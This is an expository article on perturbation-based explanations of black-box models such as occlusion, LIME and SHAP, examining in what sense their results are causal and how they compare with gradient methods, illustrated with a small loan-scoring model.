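# Perturbation-based explanations of black-box models, their causal meaning and their cost

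## How perturbing an input explains a prediction

Perturbation-based explanation is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input mattered to a particular prediction by a machine-learning model. The explainer (the program that produces the explanation) changes part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. For example, covering the dog's face in a photograph may greatly lower the probability that an image classifier gives to "dog", while covering a patch of lawn may hardly change it. The face would then get a high score and the lawn a low one. The procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a black box, a model whose internals the user cannot see.

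People want such explanations partly because a model can be right for bad reasons. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the winning system in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition competition, recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the competition's horse pictures carried one, and for years neither the organisers nor the entrants noticed. Test accuracy could not expose the fault because the test images had the watermark too. Painting over the watermark and running the classifier again would have exposed it. Samek and Müller also mention that a loan applicant rejected by a bank's AI system has, in principle, a right under European data protection law to know why, though they concede that it was unclear how this right would work in practice.

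### Models, masks and replacement values

Mathematically, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns one number, the score that needs explaining, such as the probability of "dog" or of a loan default. If a model has many outputs, the explainer picks one. A language model produces text, so the explainer has to construct a score first. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) do this for yes-or-no questions by subtracting the log-probability of one answer from that of the other.

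A feature is the unit that the explainer keeps or removes, such as a table column, a word, a sentence or an image patch. The model itself may compute with different units. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input numbers (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*), and explainers for images usually work with patches instead.

An attribution gives each feature of one input a score for its part in one output. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one real number per feature, with higher numbers for more important features. Fel adds that the difficulty lies in defining "important".

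An explanation method can get information from the model through a forward pass, which runs the model from input to output, or a backward pass, which carries derivatives from the output back through the model to the input. A backward pass requires access to the model's internals. It can produce a gradient, which lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a vanishingly small amount. Perturbation methods use only forward passes, but they need more of them.

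Most models cannot run with a hole in the input, so "removing" a feature really means putting something else in its place. That something is the replacement value: grey for an image patch, zero for a number, perhaps nothing at all for a word, which the explainer can simply delete. A fixed replacement value also goes by the name of baseline. *The Query Channel* (2026), an information-theoretic study of these methods, mentions zero and the average over the dataset as common choices. A mask $z$ records which features stay. It has one entry per feature, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "replace", so that with replacement values $b$ the model receives, in position $i$,

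$$z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b_i .$$

The simplest method in the family is occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. The score of feature $i$ is the original output minus the output without that feature:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ replaced}).$$

A positive score means that the output fell when the feature went, and a negative score means that it rose.

### A model small enough to check by hand

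Real networks are too large for anyone to work out on paper what they do with an input, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is right. A three-feature model has no such problem:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.5\,x_3 .$$

The input to explain is $(1, 1, 1)$, and the replacement value for every feature is 0. The function $\min$ returns the smaller of its two arguments, so the first term never exceeds 1, however large $x_1 + x_2$ is.

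| Run | Input | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | $0.5\,x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove $x_1$ | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove $x_3$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.5, as the formula suggests. Removing $x_1$ does not change the output, because the sum $x_1 + x_2$ drops from 2 to 1 and the term is capped at 1. The first two features are redundant because either one alone brings the term to its maximum, so removing only one has no effect.

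This kind of redundancy can arise in practical applications. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a medical example in which a patient's record contains two clinical flags, either of which is enough to trigger an immediate triage decision, so deleting only one does not change the decision. Faces pose a similar problem for image models. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) observe in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* that hiding one eye or the mouth may barely lower the score, while hiding both may lower it substantially.

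### Who has to work from outside

Many people who want an explanation cannot run a backward pass. The obvious example is users of commercial language models, who reach the model through an API, the interface by which one program sends queries to another. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) starts from the fact that this arrangement rules out gradients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) starts from the same fact and adds that perturbation becomes very expensive when the model has to generate text.

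*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) separates black-box access, where the user observes only the output, from grey-box access, where the provider also returns information such as the output's probability. This probability is useful because it can shift slightly even when a perturbation leaves the output word unchanged. Chlenski and colleagues could obtain log-probabilities from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them.

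Buyers of ready-made software are in much the same position. Fel and colleagues mention companies that use another firm's neural network through a web API or on specialised hardware. In pathology, where models read images of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) does not recommend gradient methods for a vendor's closed model, but says perturbation methods still work because they need neither gradients nor weights.

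A gradient can be useless even to a model's owner, who can inspect every part of the model. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree is a chain of threshold tests, such as "is income above 30,000?" A tiny change in a feature usually leaves every test result the same, but occasionally it changes one and makes the output jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Replacing a whole feature, by contrast, works as well on a forest as on a neural network.

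Auditors are a more contested case. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor should at minimum be able to send a system queries of the auditor's own choosing and observe the answers. They say that evidence from such queries is unambiguously about the system under audit, and that the same audit can continue after the developer changes the system's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than this kind of access. The two positions are closer than they look, because Cen and Alur are defending a minimum and accept that queries cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

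### From grey squares to Shapley values

Statisticians were removing features well before anyone tried it on deep networks. In Leo Breiman's permutation test of 2001, the analyst shuffles one column of a dataset, so that each row receives some other row's value, and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Other early methods trained a separate model for every subset of the features. Neither approach quite explains why a particular model gave a particular output for a particular input, because the permutation test describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset and retraining replaces the model with others.

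In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on the surroundings. They kept the model fixed, slid a grey square across a picture, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the ball still in view, the top prediction became "tennis ball".

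For a picture of a car, Zeiler and Fergus also looked at the feature map (an internal grid of responses to one visual pattern) that responded most strongly in the network's last convolutional layer. It responded to the lettering on the car, yet the classification suffered most when the grey square covered the wheel. A model's output may therefore depend little on a strong signal inside it, and it took a perturbation to show this.

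Three years later Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, extended the idea to any classifier, including random forests. Their method, LIME, switches off words or image patches in random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. They applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. Like the horse watermark, "Posting" happened to correlate with one class in the training data. It occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

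By 2017 there were many such methods and no agreed way to choose among them. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all describe a prediction as a sum of one contribution per feature. They proposed SHAP, which sets the contributions by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

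Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, then fitted 26 methods, from Breiman's permutation test to SHAP, into one scheme. They found that each method comes down to three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new explainers. Two explainers with different names may differ only in what they put in place of a missing feature, and so may two runs of an explainer under the same name.

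### The claim that perturbations are causal

These methods are usually distinguished from others by their causal nature. Fel describes black-box methods as "known for their causal influence on the model" and says that they are often easy to interpret and that they mitigate problems of confidence that come with gradients. But they typically require a lot of computation and scale poorly.

Read charitably, the phrase about causal influence must refer to the input's influence on the output, because a perturbation changes the input and leaves the model as it was. Fel cites three studies for the trouble with gradients and none for the causal part, which suggests he thought his readers already accepted it, and they probably did. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes perturbation methods as treating attribution as an "input-output experiment", and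 ranks them closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients because they measure how the model responds when evidence is kept or removed. Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which attributes any difference in outcome between two cases to the one circumstance in which they differ.

Chlenski and colleagues are more careful. They write that an attribution measures "the causal effect of changing the input" on the score, and "is not a complete internal mechanism". On that wording, the run without $x_1$ in the three-feature model gives a valid causal finding, that setting $x_1$ to 0, with the other two features at 1, has no effect on the output. As the formula shows, this does not imply that $x_1$ is unimportant to the model.

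## Which causal claim a perturbation can support

The finding about $x_1$ in the three-feature model concerns only how the output responds to a changed input. People who ask for an explanation often want to know something else, such as whether what $x_1$ records matters in the world, or how the model computes its answer internally. "Cause" can describe all three, and much of the dispute over whether attributions are causal comes from this ambiguity.

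### Three claims about one loan application

Suppose that the three-feature model scores loan applications, and that each feature is a yes-or-no field with 1 for yes. The field $x_1$ records whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year, $x_2$ whether a court has ordered her to pay a debt, and $x_3$ whether she has been in her job for less than a year. The output is a risk score, and the lender rejects anyone who scores above 1.2. An applicant with all three marks against her scores 1.5, so the lender turns her down. Someone explaining the rejection could make any of these claims:

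| Claim | Loan example | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Input claim: changing this input changes the model's output | Changing the job field from 1 to 0 lowers her score from 1.5 to 1.0 | A second run of the model |
| World claim: changing this fact in the world changes the outcome | If she had been in her job for longer, she would be more likely to repay | An experiment on borrowers, or a causal study of them |
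| Mechanism claim: the model reaches its output through this internal process | The model adds up the two signs of debt trouble and caps the sum at 1 | Measurements and interventions inside the model |

The second run establishes the input claim because it makes the change that claim describes, but it does not establish the world claim because no borrower is involved. People in new jobs may default more often only because both new jobs and defaults are common in towns where employers keep closing. A model trained on such data would still learn to give higher scores to people who are new in their jobs, so changing the field would lower the score even if staying in a job did nothing for anyone's ability to repay.

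The mechanism claim fails for another reason, since different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. With $s = x_1 + x_2$, one network might compute the capped sum as $s - \max(0, s - 1)$ and another as $1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$. Both equal $\min(1, s)$ for every $s$. For the rejected applicant, $s$ is 2, so $\max(0, s - 1)$ is 1 in the first network and $\max(0, 1 - s)$ is 0 in the second. Someone who could look inside the lender's network could tell which of the two it was, but no experiment confined to inputs and outputs can reveal this. Perturbations can still rule out some mechanisms. A network that added $x_1$ and $x_2$ without a cap would have given a lower score when $x_1$ went to 0, but the score did not change.

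Looking inside a model helps, but it may not single out one mechanism either. Researchers search for circuits, groups of components inside a network that together carry out some task, by altering components and watching the behaviour change. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this shows a circuit can affect the behaviour, but other circuits may be able to do the same, so calling it "the" mechanism goes beyond the evidence.

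### Why the inputs of an algorithm cause its output

Statisticians have good reason to distrust causal claims about features that move together. Take a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input, and suppose that in the data the two features are always equal and each value, 0 or 1, occurs half the time. Across the data the output averages 1/2. Among the cases with $x_2 = 1$ it averages 1, so an analyst who only looks at past cases might conclude that $x_2$ has a large effect. Someone who sets $x_2$ to 1 by hand, and leaves $x_1$ to vary as before, finds that the average is still 1/2. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X_2 = 1)$ for setting a variable, to distinguish it from observing that the variable has that value:

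$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_2 = 1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_2 = 1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses it to argue that explanations should be based on the effect of setting a variable, not on observing it. In most sciences this would be hard to do, because predicting the effect of setting a variable that nobody can set requires knowing which variables cause which. Researchers usually represent this knowledge as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Nobody has a reliable graph for income, employment, debt and default.

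Janzing and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each feature two variables, where most accounts use one. The true feature is a property of the applicant, such as how long she has been in her job. The input is the number entered into the algorithm. Normally the true feature determines the input, so the two agree, and the inputs determine the output. An intervention breaks the link between the true feature and the input. If the explainer enters 0 for time in job, the input becomes 0, but the applicant's employment history doesn't change. Causal relations among the true features therefore can't carry the change to other inputs.

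They put the result as a formula. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that the explainer fixes at chosen values $x_T$, and let $X_{\bar T}$ be the remaining inputs, which keep varying together as they do in the data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})].$$

The right-hand side contains only the model and the data. Janzing and colleagues say that computing it requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs cause the output, which anyone who has run a computer program knows. They admit that this remark "seems trivial" but include it because readers keep confusing the algorithm with the world it describes. In a footnote, they add that $Y$ is the output of the system and "not a property of the external world".

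For occlusion, the formula is simpler still. The explainer fixes every input, one at its replacement value and the others at the values on the file, so there is nothing to average over and the right-hand side is a single forward pass. The average matters when an explainer draws replacement values from data, and researchers disagree about whether that sampling should be marginal or conditional.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) similarly argues, in more formal terms, that viewing a model as a causal system clarifies matters but adds nothing formally new, because every variable in the model can be observed. Causal theory is valuable for predicting the results of experiments that nobody can perform, but anyone can perform the experiments on a model. The causal structure under study belongs to the model and "a priori has nothing to do with the one in the world". An explainer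 that can set every input freely can also create combinations that never occur in the world, such as a high income with a debt-to-income ratio that only a low income could give. The causal claim about the model still holds, because the model does respond to such a file in that way, but a lender may not care about its response to a file that no applicant could have.

The distinction between true features and inputs also matters when a rejected applicant treats the explanation as advice. If she moves to a better-paid job to clear her debts, she may improve the debt fields, but she also sets the job field back to 1. To predict her new score, she needs to know how her action spreads through the true features before it reaches the inputs. A perturbation skips this step because it changes the inputs directly. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of causal methods for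 text, likewise says that recommending actions requires reasoning about the causal relations between the features themselves.

### Pearl's rungs and the evidence for each

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Association, the lowest, concerns patterns in observed data, such as whether applicants in new jobs get higher scores. Intervention, the middle rung, concerns the effect of making a change, such as how much scores would fall on average if the lender set the job field to 0 on every file. Counterfactuals, at the top, concern a single case that has already happened, such as whether this applicant would have scored lower if her job field had been 0. Evidence from one rung does not in general answer a question from a higher one.

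Joshi and colleagues use the ladder to check claims about language models against the evidence for them. One of their examples is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from the activations at one layer (the numbers that layer passes on), this supports the associational claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If a researcher overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes, this supports the interventional claim that altering them affects refusal under the tested conditions. A counterfactual claim would be that a specific change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt to which it gave a harmful answer.

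Joshi and colleagues suspected that papers often claim more than their methods support. In a pilot study, they took 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers and compared the rung of the causal ladder implied by each claim's wording with the rung its method reached. About half of the claims (53.5%, or 47% under a more lenient coding) used words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" that can suggest a higher rung than the method reaches. The figure is rough because language models did most of the rating and agreed only moderately on how strong a claim was. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns wording and should not cast doubt on the findings themselves.

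Their treatment of feature attribution is harder to follow. In their main table of questions, they classify changing a prompt and watching the output as an intervention, and the same question about one particular run as a counterfactual. Yet when they explain how to place a method on the ladder, they put feature attribution on the lowest rung, with methods that only collect statistics. They include SHAP, LIME and even the occlusion score, $f(x)$ minus the output without feature $i$, because "no intervention on the data-generating process occurs".

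That reason is correct for a question about the world, since nobody changed the process that produces applicants and their debts. But Joshi and colleagues do not require such a change from methods that overwrite activations, which they place on the middle rung because the experimenter controls the change. The experimenter also controls the change in occlusion. In their notation the input is the activations of layer 0, so replacing an input feature and overwriting an activation are the same kind of operation at different depths. Their classification makes more sense for saliency maps, which they group with SHAP and LIME, because computing a saliency map means taking a gradient, without replacing anything (setting aside whether a gradient amounts to a very small intervention).

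An attribution depends on the baseline and the perturbation scheme, which are the analyst's choices and not properties of the model. Critics also object to this dependence, but it does not make the result an association. The measured effect of a drug depends on whether the control group gets a placebo or an older drug, and the trial is an experiment either way. The analyst therefore has to report the baseline and the perturbation scheme.

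### Running the same case twice

When a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Pearl's procedure for answering such counterfactual questions has three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer the hidden circumstances of the case, such as the patient's constitution. Action changes the variable in question. Prediction works out the new result with the hidden circumstances unchanged. Joshi and colleagues stress that abduction and prediction need a model of how the hidden circumstances act, and that most experiments on networks carry out only the action step.

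This is much easier when the model is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same output for the same input. The weights and the input completely determine the score, so there are no hidden circumstances to infer. The explainer loads the same weights, enters the same file with the job field set to 0, and gets 1.0. This is the counterfactual output for that applicant and that change, and the program itself is the structural model that Joshi and colleagues ask for. The statement "had the job field been 0, the lender's model would have given her 1.0" is therefore about as secure as a counterfactual can be.

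It is also very narrow. A model that tests whether income is above 30,000 may give the same output when the explainer replaces an income of 40,000 with 35,000, but a different output when it uses 25,000. A run with one replacement value guarantees nothing about another, unless the function has some other known property, such as never decreasing.

A counterfactual that holds for one applicant may not hold for another. Suppose a second applicant has a missed payment and a new job but no court order, so her file is $(1, 0, 1)$. She too scores 1.5, and the lender rejects her. Changing her missed-payment field to 0 lowers her score to 0.5 and gets her the loan, but the same change would not get the first applicant the loan. (Theories of actual causality address whether the missed payment was still a cause of the first applicant's rejection, given that the court order was sufficient by itself.)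 Joshi and colleagues likewise hold that a counterfactual about one run carries over to other inputs only with further assumptions or tests.

Determinism can fail in practice, because a language model that picks its words at random may give different answers to the same prompt. If the user can fix the random numbers, the original and perturbed runs again differ only in the prompt. Otherwise, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the perturbation had an effect, and the explainer has to run each version of the prompt repeatedly and compare how often each answer comes up. This comparison supports an interventional claim about frequencies, not a counterfactual claim about a particular answer. A score built from log-probabilities, such as the one Chlenski and colleagues use for yes-or-no questions, largely avoids the problem because it does not depend on which word the model draws.

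### The case for withholding the word "causal"

Some researchers would accept all of this and still not call the result causal. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) hold that causality concerns real-world phenomena. They define a model intervention effect as the change in the model's prediction when one feature goes from 0 to 1 and all the others keep their values. This is essentially occlusion, and they call it "inherently association". In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

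Janzing and colleagues would say that the sales figure does cause the prediction. Both statements are true. They seem to conflict partly because Cheng and colleagues use $Y$ for both the model's prediction and the real outcome, while Janzing and colleagues use it only for the prediction. But Cheng and colleagues also have a practical concern. A doctor or loan officer who hears that a feature "causes" high risk will probably take this as a claim about patients or borrowers, and a careful definition in the methods section won't prevent that.

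They also work out when this reading would be correct. The data must faithfully reflect the causal graph behind them, the model must exactly reproduce the conditional probabilities in the data, no relevant variable can be missing, and no feature can be an effect of the outcome. Under those conditions, a feature's model intervention effect, averaged over the dataset, is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. Domain experts could then compare two equally accurate models and prefer the one that relies on the causes they already know.

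Loan data would rarely meet the conditions for a causal reading. Illness and job loss lead to defaults, but an application form may record neither. Cheng and colleagues allow a cause to be missing if a recorded feature acts as a proxy for it, though they accept that this produces occasional false positives. Without a proxy, they rule out the causal reading. A field that records whether a collection agency has contacted the borrower would violate another condition, because the contact usually comes after the default.

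In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics of attribution methods, propose a checklist for reporting them, and list three claims that they say no standard method supports without strong assumptions about how the data arose. One is that a feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". This is a claim about the world, and they are right to reject it. Another is that increasing feature $i$ by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. This is usually wrong too, but because the score describes the difference between using the original value and a replacement value, not the slope per unit. That error has nothing to do with how the data arose, and can be shown by running the model once more with the feature increased by one unit.

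The remaining sentence is "Feature $i$ caused the prediction". As an input claim, it needs no assumption about the data. If replacing the job field lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.0, then the field's value made a difference to the score, regardless of the training set's history. The sentence is still too vague to be a good report because it omits the replacement value and the size of the effect. Sarpong and Commey justify their verdict by saying that attributions "do not compute causal effects on the world". This is true, but the sentence is about an effect on the prediction.

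Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues in support but misdescribe them. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues allow a causal reading only if the model approximates a conditional expectation and the user has correctly specified the causal graph. Janzing and colleagues require neither. They separated true features from inputs so that they could remain "agnostic about the causal relations between the true features", and their formula holds for any function $f$, even one that predicts poorly. Sarpong and Commey also paraphrase a "Theorem 3" on correlated features, which does not appear in the November 2019 version of the paper. Elsewhere in their survey, they describe replacing absent features with reference values as "a hard intervention", which is difficult to reconcile with their claim that the results are merely associations.

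Another objection comes from Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), who call SHAP and gradient-based scores "correlational" in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* and test them against interventions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on those features to predict whether a film review is positive, and computed SHAP scores for the probe. To test the scores, they removed or amplified one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved.

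The scores correlated weakly with these effects. When the researchers amplified features at the last word, the size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation with the size of its effect of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural one, where 1 is perfect agreement. They found no significant correlation for the direction of the effect. The attribution methods they computed for the neural probe agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal accuracy.

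This is a useful warning, but it is about using explanations of one system to draw conclusions about another. The SHAP scores describe how the probe uses its inputs, and the interventions show how GPT-2 uses its activations. GPT-2 need not use a feature the way an external classifier does, and the probe was right on only about three reviews in four. Changing one of the probe's inputs would still cause the probe's output to change. The scores are correlational with respect to GPT-2, much as a finding about one lender's model would be if applied to another lender's.

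### The effect of one run and the score from many

Most explainers summarize the results of more than one run of the model. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) says that methods such as occlusion, LIME and Shapley-based removal "construct interventions and summarize the resulting model changes". The interventions are experiments on the model, and the summary is arithmetic on their results. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) makes a similar division in its causal model of the standard test, which obtains two predictions under different perturbations and then computes an importance from the difference. This model covers most existing tests, but each method uses its own replacement values, reference case and way of scoring the difference.

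In the loan model, a field's Shapley value may not match any effect of changing that field. The value averages a mark's effect over every order in which the three marks can be added to a file of zeros. The missed payment raises the score by 1 if it is added before the court order and by 0 if it is added after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5, although no run moved the score by 0.5 when that field changed. The job field also has a Shapley value of 0.5, but changing it moved the score by exactly 0.5 in every run. The first applicant would get the loan by correcting the job field and gain nothing by correcting the missed payment.

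A summary score can still support a causal claim about an average, as the average result of a clinical trial does. Adding the missed payment raises this applicant's score by 0.5 when averaged over all orders, but the applicant would not have scored 0.5 less without it.

Averaging over inputs has a similar effect. A feature may push the output up in one sentence and down in another, so its average may not match its effect in either. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores for individual reviews with scores averaged over many reviews, looking only at features that were active in the individual review. For the linear probe, the individual scores correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the effect in GPT-2 (0.14), while the averaged scores correlated negatively ($-0.31$).

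### Wording the claim

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, the intervention class, which is the set of changes under consideration, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart (such as the two networks that compute the capped sum differently). Sarpong and Commey's checklist is helpful here despite their view of causation, because its opening items ask for the model, the output, the input, the definition of a feature and the baseline. Put together, these give a sentence that a single perturbed run can support:

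> In model $M$, on input $x$, changing feature $i$ from $a$ to $b$ while holding all other features fixed changed output $y$ from $p$ to $q$.

For the rejected applicant, the claim might read: "In the lender's March scoring model, changing this applicant's 'less than a year in the job' field from 'yes' to 'no' lowered the risk score from 1.5 to 1.0, with the other two fields left as submitted."

Each item is there because changing it can change the result. The model matters because the lender may retrain it in April. The output matters because a score can fall without changing the decision. With a cut-off of 0.9 instead of 1.2, the same run would have left the applicant rejected. The definition of the feature matters because removing the missed payment and the court order together, as one feature called "debt trouble", lowers the score by 1, while removing either alone does not lower it.

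When reporting a summary score, the explainer also has to state which masks the method used, how it weighted them and how many runs it made. If the method drew masks at random, the explainer also has to state how much the score varies across repeated calculations.

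## Choosing between gradients and perturbations

Perturbation methods owe much of their reputation for causal evidence to a comparison with gradients. An explainer can compute a gradient without changing the input at all, which seems to leave it with no experiment to report. But the definition of a gradient does describe a change to the input. For feature $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x \text{ with } x_i + h \text{ in place of } x_i) - f(x)}{h}.$$

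For any particular $h$, the fraction is the result of an intervention in which we change one input, leave the others alone, run the model again, and divide the change in output by the change in input. In the three-feature model at $(1, 1, 1)$, raising $x_3$ to 1.01 raises the output from 1.5 to 1.505, a ratio of 0.5. The gradient is the value that these ratios approach as the change in input shrinks to zero. The backward pass computes this limit from the model's weights for all the features at once, without carrying out the interventions.

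Both families therefore describe the effect of changing inputs, but they differ in the size of the change and the access they require. Gradients require more access to the model but, like perturbations, don't show how it computes its output. The two networks that compute the capped sum in different ways have the same gradient everywhere except at the kink, where neither has one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require any attribution method to give the same results for networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance.

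A result about tiny changes to the input can mislead when used to answer a question about large ones. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) distinguish local attributions, which describe the response to tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. In their example, a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums she has put into two investments. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so her next dollar should go into the second. But if she has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000.

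### From the slope at a point to the average along a path

The plain gradient is the simplest gradient score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. Gradient times input turns the slope into an estimate of a larger change by multiplying it by the distance from the baseline:

$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

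With a baseline of zero, this is the gradient times the input, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input goes to zero. The approximation extends the slope at $x$ in a straight line back to the baseline. It is exact for the investment model because that model is linear.

For a nonlinear model, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, let $g(x) = \min(1, 2x)$, with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At $x = 1$, the gradient and gradient times input are therefore both 0, but occlusion gives $g(1) - g(0) = 1$. This flattening, called saturation, makes a feature that accounts for the whole output look irrelevant to both gradient methods.

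The opposite error, overstating an input's effect, also occurs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit whose output is $\max(0, x - 10)$. When $x$ is slightly above 10, the output is slightly above 0, but gradient times input gives $x$ a score slightly above 10. The score drops to 0 when $x$ falls just below 10.

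A model's slope can also fluctuate sharply between neighbouring points, which gives saliency maps a speckled look. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the input and averaging the gradients of $n$ noisy copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the list of all the slopes, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise, sets the size of the change under study. For $g$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 16% of the noisy copies land below 0.5, where the slope is 2, so the average slope is about 0.32. With $\sigma = 0.1$, fewer than one copy in a million lands below 0.5, and the score is practically 0.

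Wider noise pushes some copies outside the range of valid inputs, for example by making pixels brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these copies and puts their share at up to 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping every noisy image within the valid range.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

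$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

For $g$, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 1, the same as for occlusion. Integrated gradients and occlusion must agree when there is only one feature, because the integrated gradients scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice, the explainer replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points.

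### Two redundant features

With more features they can disagree. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion is also an average slope multiplied by the feature's value (for a baseline of zero), but the average runs along a path on which only that feature moves and the others stay at their original values. Integrated gradients moves all of them together. In the three-feature model at $(1, 1, 1)$, this makes all the difference:

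| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (here equal to gradient times input) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At the input, $x_1 + x_2$ is well above the cap, so the slope for $x_1$ is 0, and removing $x_1$ alone also has no effect. On the joint path $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$, the sum is $2\alpha$, which stays below the cap for the first half of the path. In that half, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a slope of 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

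Shrikumar and colleagues open their paper with a small network that has the same fault, and they criticize both gradient and perturbation methods for it. A perturbation method can avoid this fault by removing features in groups, since removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5. Whether a method ever changes the two features together matters more here than whether it uses gradients.

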